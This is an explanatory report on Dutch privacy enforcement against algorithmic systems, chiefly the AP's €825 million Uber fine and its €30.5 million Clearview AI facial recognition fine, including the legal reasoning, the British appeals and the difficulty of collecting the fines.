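In January 2025 the ministries were still working out how to divide supervision. The AI Act required member states to designate their regulators by 2 August 2025, but the Netherlands had no implementing law by then. The AP had also objected to the long transition period for high-risk systems that government bodies already use. These bodies can run old systems until 2030 without meeting the new requirements, although the GDPR and the ban on discrimination already apply.

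The AP continued to publish risk reports, with more attention to particular products. In February 2025 it reported on chatbot apps for friendship and mental health, and that summer on software meant to recognise emotions. In 2024 it had warned that technology companies were launching generative AI too hastily, and it returned to this theme in its 2026 vision of generative AI.

### The Uber fine of August 2026

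The AP could use the GDPR, without the AI Act, to act against algorithms that processed personal data. In August 2026 it fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing them (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). When a company uses an algorithm to make a decision that significantly affects someone's life, the GDPR requires that a human be involved and that the person affected be able to object.

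The case arose from the same French drivers' complaints as the 2024 fine. Uber had suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare. In its winter 2023/2024 report, the AP had described how algorithms increasingly manage workers and argued that workers should be able to contest the results. The AP could only recommend this as coordinator, but as Uber's lead privacy regulator it could punish the company for conduct that affected drivers in another country.

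The new fine is the AP's highest, surpassing the one from 2024, and the second-highest under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta. The AP was slow to impose it, as the conduct dated from 2020 to 2022. Uber says that humans now review suspensions, that drivers can contest them and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. It considers the fine disproportionate and will challenge it.

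## The €30.5 million fine against Clearview AI

Clearview AI has no branch or subsidiary in the EU and refused to cooperate with the AP's investigation. It did not object to the fine before the deadline, so the fine is final. No court has examined the AP's reasoning, and nobody has reported a payment.

### From a photo to a name

Clearview's software copies photos of people from social media, news sites and other public web pages. The Library of Congress's summary of the decision also lists mugshots and American public databases of convicted people as sources. The software doesn't select particular people or countries. At the time of the AP's decision, the collection held more than 30 billion photos.

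Clearview also stores data that come with a photo, such as the web page's address and title. Privacy Company's *Extraterritorial enforcement of the GDPR in light of Clearview AI’s recent fine* (2024), which draws on the Italian regulator's findings, adds location, age, nationality and education to the list.

A machine-learning program then turns each face into a series of numbers, known as an embedding or vector. Two photos of the same person should produce similar numbers. Real embeddings are long, but in a simplified, invented example, a woman's holiday photo has the embedding (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and a newspaper picture of her has (0.2, 0.6, 0.1). The distance between them, the square root of the summed squares of the differences, is 0.1. A stranger's photo with the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) is about 1.0 away from the holiday photo. If the software treats any distance below 0.3 as a match,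 it links the woman's two pictures and leaves out the stranger's. A higher limit would find more pictures of her, but also more pictures of people who look like her.

A police officer who wants to identify someone uploads a "probe image", such as a still from a security camera. The software computes its code, searches for the closest codes in the database and returns the matching photos with links to their sources. The photos don't need to be labelled with names, because the source pages often name the person. Clearview has computed the codes in advance for everyone in the database, whether or not the police are interested in them.

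### An investigation without the company

The *New York Times* brought Clearview to public attention in 2020, and several European regulators acted before the AP did. The AP's investigation followed complaints from two people whose photos Clearview had processed without their knowledge, according to PwC Legal's *The Dutch Data Protection Authority strikes again* (2024). The AP opened the investigation on 6 March 2023 and sent Clearview its report on 20 June, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). It then took almost eleven months to decide on the fine.

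Clearview refused to take part in the investigation because it considered the GDPR inapplicable. The AP relied instead on public information, other regulators' findings and its own assumptions about the facts. PwC Legal warns companies that a regulator working without their cooperation may assume the worst or make mistakes. The central facts were fairly well established, since Clearview describes its service publicly and regulators in Germany, Italy and France had already confirmed that their citizens were in the database. The AP had less evidence on matters that only Clearview could explain, such as what its customers do with the results.

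### Scraping as behavioural monitoring

Clearview had no office in the EU and said it had no customers there, so the AP needed to show that the company monitored the behaviour of people in the EU. Clearview keeps adding photos, links and other data to its database, and over time these become an archive of someone's appearance and behaviour. The AP regarded this as tracking. Customers could also learn from the archive whether a person has a partner or children, where they live, what work they do and whether they smoke, which the AP considered profiling.

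PwC Legal doubts that collecting photos and links amounts to monitoring by itself, and criticises the decision for not separating the collection from the profiling. The objection is fair, because the officer who runs a search does most of the profiling. But under the GDPR's preamble, regulators should also consider the potential later use of profiling techniques when they assess whether someone is being tracked. Clearview collects faces so that its customers can identify people later, which makes the two activities hard to separate.

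The AP also ruled that the GDPR's exception for police work covers only processing by the authorities or directly on their behalf, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*. Clearview builds the database and computes the codes as a private company, before any police force sends it a photo.

### Legitimate interest after the tennis ruling

Clearview offered no legal basis, so the AP considered which one the company could have used. The only remaining option was legitimate interest, and the AP found that Clearview's business interests did not qualify. It objected that the company's whole business depended on infringing people's privacy. The database could be used to follow someone throughout their life, and people who had never dealt with Clearview could not reasonably expect it to use their photos in this way.

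Less than five months after the decision, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Dutch tennis association case, C-621/22, that a commercial interest can be legitimate. If the AP rejected Clearview's interest merely because it was commercial, that part of its reasoning no longer holds. The rest very probably still holds, because the Court kept the necessity and balancing tests and gave weight to what people could reasonably expect. The Court also suggested that the association could have asked its members before passing on their data.

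The tennis association's members had at least joined it and given it their details. The people in Clearview's database had done neither, and Clearview used their faces for something far more intrusive than sponsors' advertising. A court applying the tennis ruling to Clearview would probably reach the AP's conclusion at the balancing step.

The AP's second finding does not depend on the tennis ruling. Clearview processes biometric data to identify people, which Article 9 prohibits without a specific exception, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. PwC Legal asked why the AP had examined legitimate interest first when the biometric finding seemed sufficient. The biometric finding is now a stronger basis for the decision than the finding on legitimate interest.

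### Photos that people put online themselves

Article 9's ban on using biometric data has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". Clearview takes its photos from public pages, but the AP said that a photo's presence online does not prove that the person in it chose to publish it. Someone else may have posted it. A user with a private social media profile may be unable to hide the profile picture, or may not know how.

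These examples leave out people who deliberately post a portrait publicly. In FLIB's *Dutch DPA fines for GDPR violation*, the lawyer Jop Fellinger calls the reasoning somewhat hasty and points to a better argument in the AP's scraping guidance, published two weeks before the decision. According to the guidance, someone who publishes a photo of their face has not published the biometric code that software can extract from it. That argument would also cover portraits posted deliberately. According to a summary reprinted by PogoWasRight, the Austrian regulator had also treated the extraction of facial features as biometric processing in an earlier case against Clearview.

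### Missing information and unanswered requests

The AP found Clearview's privacy statements unclear and incomplete. They lacked required information, such as the purposes of the processing, who receives the data and how long the company keeps it. Clearview had also made no effort to inform people directly. PwC Legal wonders whether it could have relied on the exception for disproportionate effort, given the number of people involved. The exception might excuse Clearview from writing to each of them, but it would still need a complete privacy statement, because a company that uses the exception must make the information public.

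Two people had asked Clearview for access to their data and received no answer. The AP treated this as one violation and Clearview's general refusal to handle such requests as another. The refusal matters because an access request is the obvious way for people to find out whether they are in the database.

Clearview had also failed to appoint a representative in the EU. The AP recorded the violation but did not fine the company for it, since Italy and Greece had already done so.

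### The sum and the four orders

In setting the fine, the AP considered that the violations affected many people in the Netherlands, including children. It also concluded that Clearview had acted deliberately, because the company continued despite knowing of the sanctions in other EU countries.

The summaries by the EDPB and the Library of Congress give the €30.5 million as a single amount and don't divide it by violation. The total exceeds the GDPR's fixed ceiling of €20 million. The alternative ceiling of 4% of annual turnover would allow a fine this large only for a company with a turnover of at least €762.5 million, and nothing suggests that Clearview comes close. The AP more likely fined separate conduct separately, for example the unlawful database and the refusal to give people access. If so, no single fine could exceed €20 million, and the others must total at least €10.5 million.

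The AP added four orders, with penalties of up to €5.1 million in total if Clearview did not comply:

1. Stop the unlawful processing and delete the data already collected.
2. Give people the information that Article 14 requires.
3. Answer the complainants' access requests and those of other people in the Netherlands.
4. Appoint a representative in the EU and tell the AP and the EDPB how to reach them.

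The first order probably protects only people in the Netherlands. CAIDP's *Dutch Watchdog Fines Clearview AI € 30.5 Mio for Privacy Breach* quotes the order as concerning people "within the territory of the Netherlands". This matches the violations listed by the EDPB and the rule that, without a one-stop shop, each regulator acts for people in its own country. PwC Legal describes the order as protecting everyone in the EU, and the Library of Congress writes that the orders effectively require Clearview to cease its operations in the EU, but the order's own wording is better evidence.

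Even the narrower order is difficult to carry out, because a photo rarely shows where its subject lives. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, said this was why the company could not delete French residents' data. The defence is weak, because Clearview chose to collect photos from the whole world. Clearview also told the Hamburg regulator that it had deleted certain data, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia.

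### Clearview's defence

Jack Mulcaire, Clearview's chief legal officer, called the decision unenforceable. He said the company had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU and did nothing else that would make it subject to the GDPR (The Next Web, *The Dutch are having none of Clearview AI harvesting your photos*, 2024). But the GDPR's monitoring test depends on where the monitored people are, not where the company has offices or customers, so the dispute comes down to whether Clearview's activities count as monitoring.

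Clearview describes itself as a search engine for public images, available only to government agencies and their contractors. It says the service has helped police identify suspects and many victims of child exploitation. Wolfsen accepted that facial recognition can help detect crime, but objected to a commercial company offering it.

In Germany, journalists used a tool similar to Clearview's in the search for a domestic terrorist who had been in hiding for decades. After the search succeeded, the governing parties proposed giving the federal police access to databases of this kind. Legal scholars replied that this would breach the German constitution and EU law. The example supports the claim that face searches can solve cases, but their usefulness does not give a private company a legal basis for collecting the faces.

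### The British courts

Clearview did defend itself in Britain, which kept the text of the GDPR largely unchanged after Brexit. The ICO fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction.

Although the ICO lost that ruling, the tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was related to its customers' monitoring of people in the UK, according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO*. The ICO lost because those customers were foreign police and security services, whose activities the tribunal considered to be outside the law's scope. The AP rejected the argument about scope seven months later.

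In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal sided with the ICO on three of its four grounds. It ruled that a private company doesn't share a foreign state's immunity when it sells services to that state. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that the tribunal also interpreted behavioural monitoring broadly. Automated collection, sorting and storage of data are enough if someone, even another organisation, may later use the data for profiling, and no human has to look at it in the meantime. This answers the doubt about the AP's decision, because collection can count as monitoring even when customers do the profiling.

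The tribunal sent the rest of the case to a new First-tier Tribunal, as Faegre Drinker's *Decision of the UK Information Commissioner's Office Tribunal on Clearview AI* (2025) notes. Clearview then obtained permission to go to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The appeal has three grounds, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*:

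1. Whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour.
2. If it doesn't, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers.
3. Whether work for foreign states puts the processing outside the law.

Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO in the case, argues that Clearview must lose the whole appeal if it loses on the first ground. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. There appears to be no judgment yet.

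The Court of Appeal has to interpret the EU's GDPR as well as the British version, so its judgment will be the most authoritative test so far of the AP's view of monitoring. The judgment will not bind Dutch courts, and a win for Clearview would leave the Dutch fine in place, but it would give other companies an argument against similar decisions.

### Trying to make Clearview pay

Solomon found that Clearview had not paid any of its EU fines by April 2025. France, Italy and Greece had each fined it €20 million, bringing the total with the Dutch fine to €90.5 million. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), France demanded a further €5.2 million in April 2023 because Clearview had sent no proof that it had complied with an October 2022 order. The order required Clearview to stop processing the data of people in France and delete the data it held.

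Greece sent its decision against Clearview through the foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, which could not deliver it because nobody from the company came to receive it. The Greek tax authority could not collect the fine either, since Clearview has no economic activity in Greece. No treaty obliges the United States to enforce such fines, and American law does not generally treat foreign administrative penalties as binding. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had never expected payment and had wanted to "name and shame" the company.

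The AP tried to put pressure on those it might be able to reach by warning Dutch organisations that using Clearview is illegal and could lead to heavy fines. It can carry out this threat, but the threat has little effect on a company that says it has no Dutch customers.

The AP also began to investigate whether it could fine Clearview's directors personally. Wolfsen argued that directors are liable if they know of a violation and have the power to stop it but don't. The AP's finding that Clearview acted deliberately would help establish that knowledge. A personal fine would be hard to collect from a director who lives in the United States, though it could matter to one who travels to Europe or owns property there. The AP confirmed the inquiry to Solomon in 2025 but refused to release documents about its contact with Clearview. It has announced no result since.

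The AP also urged lawmakers to consider criminal penalties and ways to enforce fines outside the EU. In October 2025, the digital rights group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, but no charges have become public. Austrian law makes some deliberate privacy violations a crime, so prosecutors could pursue individuals, while the regulator had only been able to rule against the company.

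Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet. This closely matches Clearview's method, and the ban allows no balancing of interests. It is doubtful that the Act makes it harder for Clearview to dispute that EU law applies, although PwC Legal expected this before the ban took effect. The Act covers foreign suppliers that bring a system onto the EU market or whose system's output is used in the EU, and Clearview could argue that neither applies to it. For the GDPR to apply, it is enough that Clearview monitors people who are in the EU.

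Clearview's database has grown to more than 60 billion images, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*. That is twice the figure in the AP's decision, though part of the growth may have come before the fine was announced, since Privacy Company already put the total at 50 billion in September 2024. Neither figure shows how many of the images are of people in the Netherlands.
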